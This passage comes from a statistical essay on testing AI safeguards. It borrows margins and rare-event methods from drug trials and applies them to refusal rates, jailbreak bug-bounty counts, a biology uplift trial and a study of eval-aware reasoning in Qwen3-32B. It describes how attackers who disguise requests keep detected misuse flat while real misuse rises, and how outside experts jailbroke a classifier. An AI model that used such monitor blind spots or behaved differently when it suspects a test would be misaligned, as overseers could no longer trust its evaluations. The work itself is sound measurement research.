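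Whether a user sends another message is also a narrow measure of harm. For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals raised the rate of sending one by an estimated 8.2 points, with a very wide interval, but 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the refused request, so the increase doesn't show that users were satisfied. Still, the method needs only logs that a company already holds and costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A developer could run it on its own traffic and estimate the harm of a refusal much better than these datasets allow.

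### Margins in drug trials

Many fields choose the margin by convention because consequences are hard to quantify. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016) describes the US drug regulator's approach to trials that compare a new drug with an established one, usually because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The company first estimates the old drug's whole effect from past trials, normally taking the cautious end of the confidence interval, and this estimate is called M1. A new drug that is worse than the old one by M1 may have no effect. A smaller margin, M2, is the largest loss of the old drug's effect that would be acceptable for patients, which is a matter of clinical judgement. The usual choice for M2 is now half of M1.

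A developer who wants to replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one shouldn't accept the loss of half the effect. In automated tests, Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, an effect of 81.6 percentage points. A replacement that kept half of that effect would let about 45% of attacks succeed. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. A company that sets the margin as a fraction of the effect has to consider what the loss would mean for patients.

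Drug companies disliked how much this approach leaves to opinion. In its comments on the FDA's draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the industry, called the decision about M2 "subjective" and argued that meeting M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version contained no new definition. That was probably unavoidable, because past trials can show the old drug's benefit but not how much of it patients should give up.

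Over-refusal is more like a side effect of a safeguard than a loss of its benefit. The FDA document doesn't cover trials of a drug's safety, but the European draft does, and it bases their margin on clinical considerations such as how large an increase in risk is acceptable. For a classifier, this again means working out the consequences of extra refusals.

The two agencies also differ on whether a new drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this, for example when the drug has been shown to be safer. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin when a company plans a trial, and prefers to weigh proven ones afterwards. The European rule is better for system cards. A developer may reasonably accept 0.38 pp more refusals in order to block help with chemical weapons, but that benefit doesn't make the rise any smaller.

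### Different margins for over-refusal and misuse

A margin that suits over-refusal can be far too wide for misuse. At 100 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in misuse would mean that the system gave harmful help in 500,000 more conversations each day. If the rate had been one in 100,000, that would be about a 500-fold increase.

An absolute margin, in percentage points, usually makes sense for over-refusal, because each extra refusal inconveniences one more person whether the earlier rate was 0.1% or 10%. For misuse on live traffic, a relative margin, such as a rise of no more than 10% of the earlier rate, is often safer. But a 10% rise in a high misuse rate can still mean a lot of harm, so some developers will need both margins.

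Baselines that change over time are another reason to use relative margins. In the FDA's example, past trials showed that a clot-dissolving drug reduced deaths after a heart attack by at least 2.1 pp, so the trial of a new drug had to rule out an increase of half that, 1.05 pp. As general care improved, fewer patients died even without the drug, and its absolute benefit was likely to shrink, so the margin for a later drug was a ratio. The comparison drug reduced deaths by at least 22%, and the new drug had to keep at least half of this reduction, so its death rate could be at most 1.14 times as high (0.89/0.78). The upper limit for this ratio in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug. The share of chatbot users with bad intentions can also fall, which may make an absolute margin for misuse far too generous.

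Small differences in an attack's success rate may matter a lot, even in laboratory tests, where the rate can be high enough for an absolute margin to look reasonable. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which a dangerous scientific process has many steps and an attacker gets detailed help with each one 60% of the time. If a process has ten independent steps and the attacker needs detailed help with all of them, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 65% per step, it is about 1.3%. A margin of 5 percentage points on the measured rate would therefore allow the attacker's chance of success to more than double.

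### What past releases can show

A developer can also look at how much refusal rates have varied in the past. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports production refusal rates of 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% for four classifier systems. The highest and lowest differ by 0.037 percentage points. An equivalence test with that margin and a baseline of 1.2% would need about 1.5 million conversations in each group.

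A margin based on a developer's past variation reflects what is normal for that developer, which may not be acceptable to anyone else. A company whose carelessness let its refusal rate swing by 3 percentage points with every release would get a generous margin as a result.

Refusal rates from past systems can inform a prior, but the analyst has to decide which systems count. Four of those rates suggest that one classifier system will differ from the next by a few hundredths of a percentage point, while Anthropic's early prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic, suggests that adding a classifier can have a very large effect. For the equivalent problem in drug trials, the FDA advises companies to generally include every relevant past study, because dropping the disappointing ones biases the estimate, and to check that the conditions of those studies resemble current ones. A developer could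 leave out the prototype for failing that check, since its team deliberately put robustness ahead of limiting refusals, but should explain the decision.

An informed prior can also determine the result before the study begins. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2 pp, the probability that the classifiers changed the refusal rate by less than 0.5 pp was 98.8% before the study and 98.7% after it.

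### Two judgements of the same 0.38 points

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tuned their classifiers by looking for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within three limits. On WildChat, the thresholds could raise false positives by at most 0.5 pp in multi-turn conversations, and the false-positive rate on single-turn queries could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, they could raise false positives by at most 5 pp. These limits were set for tuning, not as margins for a test on live traffic. Tuning to catch more jailbreaks also tends to push false positives up to whatever limit is set.

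Sharma and colleagues described the 0.38 percentage-point rise in refusals on live traffic as a limited drawback and said the classifiers "maintain deployment viability". Their public announcement spoke of "only minimal additional cost". A year later, they wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same system's computing cost and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* listed the rise as one of the system's tradeoffs and said it increased users' frustration.

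The same 0.38 pp looked tiny next to a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but wasteful next to a new system that refused 0.05%. This change in description isn't dishonest, because refusals are harder to justify once a developer can avoid them. But researchers presenting a new system also have a reason to stress the old one's faults, just as they earlier had a reason to play them down. A margin published in 2025 would have given readers a firmer standard for judging the figure than either description.

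The later paper also calls 0.38% a refusal rate, but the first paper reported it as an increase in the refusal rate, so the full rate must have been higher if Claude refused any conversations on its own. Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original. This comparison may be fairer than it looks, because the 0.05% appears to count only what the classifiers flagged. However, the 0.38 percentage points were a share of conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries.

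The 2026 paper's own comparison gives a much smaller improvement. It includes a version of the older design with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, and this version refused 0.073% of production queries. The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about 32%, so much of the 87% may come from the change in thresholds or units.

### Ten releases, each slightly worse

If each release is compared only with the one before it, a margin of 0.5 percentage points can let the refusal rate rise from 1.2% to 6.2% over ten releases. Relative margins compound, so ten rises of 25% would multiply the rate by more than nine. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep.

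An equivalence test will usually stop a release that raises the refusal rate by the full 0.5 pp, but smaller rises pass easily if the sample is large. If every release adds 0.2 pp and the developer tests 100,000 conversations in each group, each release has at least a 98% chance of passing against its predecessor. After ten such releases, the refusal rate has risen by 2 pp. If the developer instead compares every release with the original, the third will almost certainly fail because its refusal rate is 0.6 pp higher.

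Because traffic and tests change, the developer has to keep the old system available and run it on current prompts. The baseline should also be the best release so far. If Anthropic kept comparing new classifiers with the 2025 version, refusals could climb from 0.05% most of the way back to 0.38% without any release looking worse than the baseline. A developer with a good reason to accept a permanent rise can reset the baseline if it says so publicly.

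The penalty for a refusal can also change over time. Kireyev's estimates for GPT-4 fell from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8 across three versions released within a year. Kireyev suggests repeating the measurement regularly, perhaps every quarter. A developer who bases a margin on this penalty would have to review the margin too.

### Who should choose the margin, and when

A developer usually gains from a finding of no change, and a wide margin makes that finding easier to get. This conflict of interest is more serious for misuse, where most of the victims are people other than its users, than for over-refusal, where a company that annoys its users will lose some of them. A developer can therefore reasonably propose its own margin for over-refusal, but a regulator or an independent evaluator should set the margin for misuse, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.

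Commercial measures make this conflict worse. A company that counted only lost conversations would conclude that it should refuse less, even when a request is dangerous. Kireyev recognises this risk and asks companies that use the method to report the tradeoff between harm and benefit, not engagement alone.

Whoever chooses the margin should publish it before the data come in. A good pre-registration also names the set of requests, the definition of a refusal, the sample size, the baseline system and any prior. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages later changes to a margin, because a company can't easily prove that the results didn't prompt them.

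Pre-registration fixes the margin but doesn't ensure that it is sensible. With 5,000 conversations in each group and no true change, a developer has a 49% chance of passing an equivalence test at 0.5 pp and an over 99% chance at 1 pp. It could register 1 pp just because that test is easier to pass. The European draft calls this an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says a company should instead admit that a trial of feasible size can't show what it needs to show.

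A margin can also be too wide if the baseline rate is lower than expected. If a developer registers a margin of 0.5 pp because it expects a baseline of 1.2%, and the baseline turns out to be 0.2%, refusals could more than triple and still be within the margin. To avoid this, the developer could register a rule instead of a number, such as 0.5 pp or 40% of the baseline rate, whichever is smaller.

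Pre-registration doesn't guarantee a careful study either. The FDA points out that sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments. This can make a trial designed to find a difference fail, but in a non-inferiority trial it can produce a false success. For example, if a developer's grader missed half of all refusals, a true rise of 0.8 percentage points would look like 0.4 points, and a large enough study would pass at a pre-registered margin of 0.5 points.

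## Misuse rates, where events are few

Each of the two groups of 5,000 conversations in the classifier example contained dozens of refusals. Misuse is usually much rarer. A test of a good safeguard may involve hundreds of thousands of queries and record only two or five serious failures. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few events, and the large number of queries can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

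### Why the number of failures matters most

If each of n queries has a small probability p of causing a failure, the number of failures, k, approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Only the product of n and p appears in this formula, so a system that fails once in 100,000 queries and receives 200,000 has the same spread of counts as one that fails once in a million and receives 2 million. The standard deviation of the count is √λ, which is 71% of the mean when a test expects 2 failures, 20% when it expects 25 and 10% when it expects 100. Extra queries therefore make a failure rate more precise only if they produce extra failures.

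McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that estimating a rate to within 40% of its own value takes about 24,000 trials if the rate is one in a thousand and 24 million if it is one in a million. Both samples would contain about 24 events. They recommend a margin of error between 10% and 50% of the rate, which requires about 380 events for a 10% margin and about 15 for a 50% margin.

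With few events, the usual formula for a confidence interval can give a lower limit below zero. The exact interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 avoids this by working directly from the probabilities of the counts. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. For rare events, the limits on the expected number of events depend almost entirely on the observed count.

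| Failures observed | Exact 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 |

Dividing by the number of queries turns these limits into rates. The name "exact" is slightly misleading. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) explains that these intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time because counts are whole numbers. The intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be, which is acceptable for a claim about safety.

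### The rule of three

A test that records no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3.7 in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

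If a system gives no harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million prompts without a failure. Rates that low can matter for large services. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, would produce about one a day.

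*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a safeguard either leaves the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 or halves it. The likelihood ratio for zero failures in n prompts is then

[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts the ratio is 0.77, so a reader who gave the higher rate a probability of 50% before the test should still give it about 43%. A ratio of 1 to 20 would take about 6,000 prompts, or about 600,000 if both rates were a hundred times lower. For a fixed number of prompts, a clean test is therefore less informative when the harm is rarer.

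Some researchers try to avoid these sample sizes by making failures more common during the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which ordinary sampling can't feasibly measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harm, then gives less weight to answers the original model was less likely than the steered one to produce.

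*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's possible answers to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. If the grader labels answers correctly, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. It can therefore disprove a claim that the model never answers that prompt harmfully, but it can't support a claim that harm is rare, which would require an upper bound. The method also measures only what a model does with a given prompt, not how often real users will send such prompts.

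### Failure counts for four classifier systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports how its four classifier systems performed against paid testers, who tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A strategy that worked on more than five counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The oldest system checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers, while the exchange classifier judged each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system saved computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier, and the production system's first stage used even less computation.

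The rates and exact 95% intervals below are per million queries.

| System | Failures | Queries | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The paper says that the two-stage system's rate "matches" the exchange classifier's. To compare two small counts, an analyst can treat their total as fixed and look at how it divides between the two systems, a method that goes back to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940. Together, the two systems had 7 failures in 795,000 queries. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the queries, or 28.4%, so if the failure rates were equal, each failure would have had a 28.4% chance of coming from that classifier. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure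 rates* (2020) explains that this method works whatever the underlying failure rate is, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it.

If the two systems had the same failure rate, the exchange classifier's expected number of failures would be 1.99, and it had 2. But an exact 95% interval for its share of the failures runs from 3.7% to 71%, so the two-stage system's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 10 times the exchange classifier's. "Matches" is true of the observed rates, but these data can't rule out a large difference in the underlying rates in either direction.

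The paper also uses the exchange classifier's 2 failures to claim an improvement over the older system, which had 13. It describes this as 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, although the counts give 2.1. If the failure rates were equal, the exchange classifier would be expected to have 3.7 of the 15 failures, and the chance of 2 or fewer would be about 0.25. The ratio of its rate to the older system's has an interval from 0.05 to 2.1, so it may be much safer or twice as easy to break. Lancaster's mid-P correction, which Cousins and colleagues recommend when approximate coverage is acceptable, lowers the p-value only to about 0.17.

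Anthropic has somewhat better evidence that its newer designs are safer as a group. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.045. However, this comparison was chosen after the results were known and combines three different systems.

No tester found a strategy that got the production system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, while the older system had four such failures. Even if the production system were no better, there would be about a 37% chance that all four failures would fall among the older system's 695,000 queries and none among the production system's 198,000.

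### What each method says about these counts

A difference test finds no statistically significant difference in either comparison. If the newer system's true failure rate were half the older system's, a study would need roughly 2.5 million queries per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

With so few failures, an equivalence test can't pass with any useful margin. For the two systems with "matching" rates, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.21 to 7.0, so the test would pass only if the margin allowed a sevenfold increase in failures. A twofold margin is easier to defend. If there is no true difference, a test with that margin needs about 36 failures per system to have an 80% chance of passing. Collecting that many would take about 4 million queries at the observed rate.

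The Bayes factor for exactly equal rates depends on the prior even more than it did for refusals.

| Prior if the rates differ | BF01, two-stage system and exchange classifier | BF01, exchange classifier and older system |
|---|---|---|
| Each rate equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% | 52,000 | 28,000 |
| Every division of the expected failures equally likely | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Normal on the log odds ratio, standard deviation 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

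The top row shows the independent-rates test, which is even less suited to failure rates than to refusal rates. It gives overwhelming support for "no difference" even in the comparison that Anthropic presents as an improvement. Its Bayes factor also grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the same 7 failures from ten times as many queries would give a Bayes factor of about 520,000, although they would be no better evidence of which system was safer.

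The other priors give Bayes factors close to 1, which is reasonable for 7 or 15 failures. The factors are also similar for the two comparisons, so a developer could not use them to conclude that one pair of systems was equally safe and the other was not.

Testing for a small effect is only slightly more informative. With the log-odds prior, the probability that the two-stage system and the exchange classifier have failure rates within a factor of two rises from 51% before the test to about 71% after. Few people should be satisfied with 71%, because the remaining possibilities include one safeguard failing more than twice as often as the other.

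All these calculations are too optimistic because they treat each query as an independent trial. A tester developing one strategy may send thousands of similar queries. The production system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or nearly two a minute. One skilled tester could also account for several failures. If so, the strength of the evidence depends more on how many people tried to break each system than on how many queries they sent.

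Anthropic also changed the test between rounds. For the two-stage and production systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes probably helped the testers, so the newer systems may be better than their counts suggest. But the new questions could have been harder, which would have the opposite effect.

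The number of queries depends partly on the classifiers, because Anthropic counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This was a sensible way to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, but a stricter classifier would push more people above the threshold, which would add queries to the total and could make the failure rate look lower.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

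The same problem arises in experiments on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to language models helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The study tested access rather than a safeguard, and the models ran without safety classifiers. But its main outcome is closely related to misuse, and it produced a null result from very few events.

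The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which only 4 of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

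The one-sided p-value was 0.759. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models might therefore have reduced the success rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, which would have given it about 90% power. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. They rightly describe the trial as underpowered. This was no obvious fault of theirs, since it is hard to predict how rarely novices will succeed at something nobody has tested on this scale.

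A Bayesian model, fitted to all five tasks after the results were seen, estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model gave an 85.5% probability that access helps with a typical task. If the distribution for a typical task is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability that access more than doubles the success rate is about 13%.

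Participants with language models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, where success was common, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). Measuring more common events is one of the best ways to learn more from a small study, but progress on early steps may not predict success at the whole sequence.

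Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Anthropic used the same phrase about its classifiers and over-refusal, and it is no better supported here. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the intervals allow for a doubling, which many people would call substantial when the task resembles making a virus. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but weak evidence that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

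### Detected misuse and actual misuse

In a laboratory test, the experimenter knows which prompts are attacks and can grade every answer. A company that monitors a public service sees only the misuse it detects. If misuse occurs in a share p of n conversations and the monitor catches a share s of it, the expected number of detected cases is

n × p × s.

Suppose misuse occurs in 20 of every million conversations and the monitor catches half of it. The company will record about 10 cases per million. If a new safeguard leads attackers to disguise their requests, misuse could double to 40 per million while the share caught falls to a quarter. The company would still record about 10, and with a large enough sample the detected rate would pass any equivalence test.

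Conversely, a company that improves its monitor will detect more misuse even if the true rate hasn't changed, and may wrongly blame a safeguard it introduced at the same time.

The rule of three needs the same correction. With no detected cases in n conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/(n × s), where s is the share of misuse the monitor catches. For a million conversations, that is 3 per million with a perfect monitor and 10 per million with one that catches 30% of misuse. If s is unknown, the upper limit is 100%. *Missing data as data* makes the similar point that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's population is much more reassuring than hearing of none from 10%.

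Medicine has long had this problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. Developers should be at least as cautious, because attackers, unlike most patients with side effects, have a reason to hide what happened.

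Detected misuse is especially weak evidence of how much misuse occurs when the monitor and the safeguard rely on the same classifier. If the safeguard blocks everything the classifier flags as harmful, every successful attack is one the classifier missed. The company's records will show many blocked attempts and no successful misuse, however much there is.

Anthropic's two-stage system shows how much a failure count can depend on who is testing. No tester in the reward programme found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The upper limit of about 5 failures per million queries, calculated from zero failures in 569,000, therefore applies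 only to attackers like those in the programme, not to more capable ones.

A developer can estimate s by adding known examples of misuse to the monitored conversations and measuring the fraction the monitor catches. This is worth doing before and after introducing any new safeguard. The method tends to overestimate s because the examples resemble attacks the developer already knows about. Reviewing a random sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag would avoid this bias, but if 10 in every million of them contained misuse, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

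## Repeated prompts, grading errors and the true size of a sample

Misuse tests often have too few events. Refusal tests can have very large samples, because a developer can easily collect tens of thousands of responses by sending the same prompts repeatedly. But responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. A large sample also doesn't correct errors caused by a grader that mislabels refusals or by prompts that differ from real users' requests.

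### Fifty thousand responses from 500 prompts

Suppose a developer sends each of 500 prompts to a model 100 times and reports a sample of 50,000 responses. The effective sample size is the number of independent responses that would carry as much information. To calculate it, the developer divides 50,000 by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of responses per prompt and r is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, r is 0 and each response is new information. If the model always refuses some prompts and always answers the rest, r is 1 and 99 of every 100 responses only repeat the first.

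The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each response has variance σ², the average of m independent responses has variance σ²/m. If every pair of responses instead has correlation r, each response has covariance rσ² with the m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r.

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 50,000 responses are equivalent to about 990 independent ones.

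| Responses to each of 500 prompts | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.5 | Effective size, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 909 | 667 | 526 |
| 10 | 2,632 | 909 | 549 |
| 100 | 4,587 | 990 | 555 |
| Unlimited | 5,000 | 1,000 | 556 |

If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, sending 1,000 different prompts once each would be slightly more informative than sending 500 prompts 100 times each, and would take a fiftieth as many queries.

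An analyst who treats the 50,000 responses as independent will get a standard error about seven times too small (√50.5 ≈ 7.1). As a result, if the two groups use different prompts and refusals truly rise by the full margin, a non-inferiority test that should pass 5% of the time will pass about 41% of the time.

A paired design reduces this problem. If the intervention changes every prompt's refusal rate by the same amount, collecting more responses per prompt will keep making the estimate more precise. But interventions often affect some prompts more than others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured how an earlier exchange in a conversation changes whether a model answers a request. For Claude Opus 5, with 60 requests, collecting ten responses to each instead of one narrowed the 95% interval from ±12.9 to ±8.6 percentage points.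 Unlimited responses would have narrowed it only to about ±7.9 points, because the effect varied so much between requests.

### Clustered standard errors

Prompts can also be related without being identical. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought a standard solution from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language-model tests. The analyst groups related questions into clusters and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

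SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, s̄ is the average score and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a comparison on the same questions, the analyst uses the difference between the two scores on each question instead.

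Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each maths question in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of the ratio of the standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
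|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information. MGSM resembles the safety tests in the Opus 5 system card, which cover seven languages. If Anthropic calculated its error bars for those tests without accounting for the overlap between translations, they are probably too narrow.

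Miller also warns against setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero just to make repeated answers agree. In Miller's simplified true-or-false example, the model then always gives the answer it previously gave more than half the time. If refusals worked the same way, an intervention that raised a prompt's refusal rate from 10% to 40% would seem to have no effect, because at zero temperature the model would never refuse the prompt, either before or after the intervention.

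Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which matters for experiments on live traffic. Suppose a developer turns a classifier on for 1,000 randomly chosen users and leaves it off for 1,000 others, then counts refusals in five conversations from each user. If the totals are again 79 and 60 refusals, and r, the correlation between outcomes for the same user, is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 95% interval for the difference in refusal rates then widens from (−0.08, +0.84) to (−0.24, +1.00) percentage points. This problem affects the actual classifier study less, because few of 5,000 conversations drawn at random from a large service will share a user.

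The correlation depends heavily on how the prompts were made. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on school problems generated from templates, where r was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software repository were much less alike, with a typical r of 0.034, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

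Clustered methods need enough clusters to work. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With coding tasks from a single repository, coverage was 0%, because the variation between repositories can't be estimated from one. Estimating r from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect restored coverage to at least 93%. But for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, this method's coverage was only 76% with ten templates. That is a serious limitation for misuse tests, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

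The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to publish guidance on these problems. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency thinks that common practice often relies on unstated assumptions and confuses different measures of performance. For example, evaluators may confuse how a model performs on 500 particular prompts with how it would perform on all similar prompts. Running the same 500 prompts many times can measure the first almost exactly but still leave the second uncertain, and most claims about an intervention concern the second. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models that estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. NIST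 also sought comments until March 2026 on a separate draft of preliminary practices, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Normal approximations in small tests

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

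The problem is much worse for rare refusals. If the true refusal rate is 1%, a test with 100 independent prompts will produce no refusals 37% of the time, and the usual formula then gives an interval of zero width. Overall, the formula's intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's interval instead includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. For one refusal in 100, the usual interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, while Wilson's runs from 0.18% to 5.4%. A developer who used the usual interval could wrongly rule out a refusal rate of 4%.

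These methods still assume independent responses. Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were unreliable in small samples too. A test with 50,000 responses from 40 prompts counts as small here because it has only 40 clusters.

### A change of 0.77 points in 44 prompts

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) drew a very large sample from few prompts in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They studied responses in which the open model Qwen3-32B wrote, in its reasoning, that the user might be testing it. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off either just before or just after such a sentence, then had the model continue ten times from each point. For sentences about a test of the model's capabilities, they collected 14,240 continuations from before the sentence and 14,240 from after it. Both sets came from the same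 44 prompts, so each prompt supplied an average of about 324 continuations per set.

The paper reports that keeping the sentence raised refusals by 0.77 percentage points, which it marks as not significant without giving an interval or naming the test. The comparison included only continuations that didn't mention testing again, which left 8,974 of 14,240 with the sentence and 5,606 of 14,240 without it. Refusal rates in these groups were 44.9% and 32.9%, a difference of 12.0 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the reported 0.77, which may be an average across prompts that counts every prompt equally.

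A related result gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. For sentences about a test of the model's safety, the same comparison showed a rise of 3.94 points (p = 0.0009), which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error would have been about 0.7 if all the continuations had been treated as independent, so the calculation seems to allow for some similarity within prompts. If the standard error for the capabilities comparison was also 1.2 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +3.1 points. A rise of three points is therefore still possible even if 0.77 is the right estimate.

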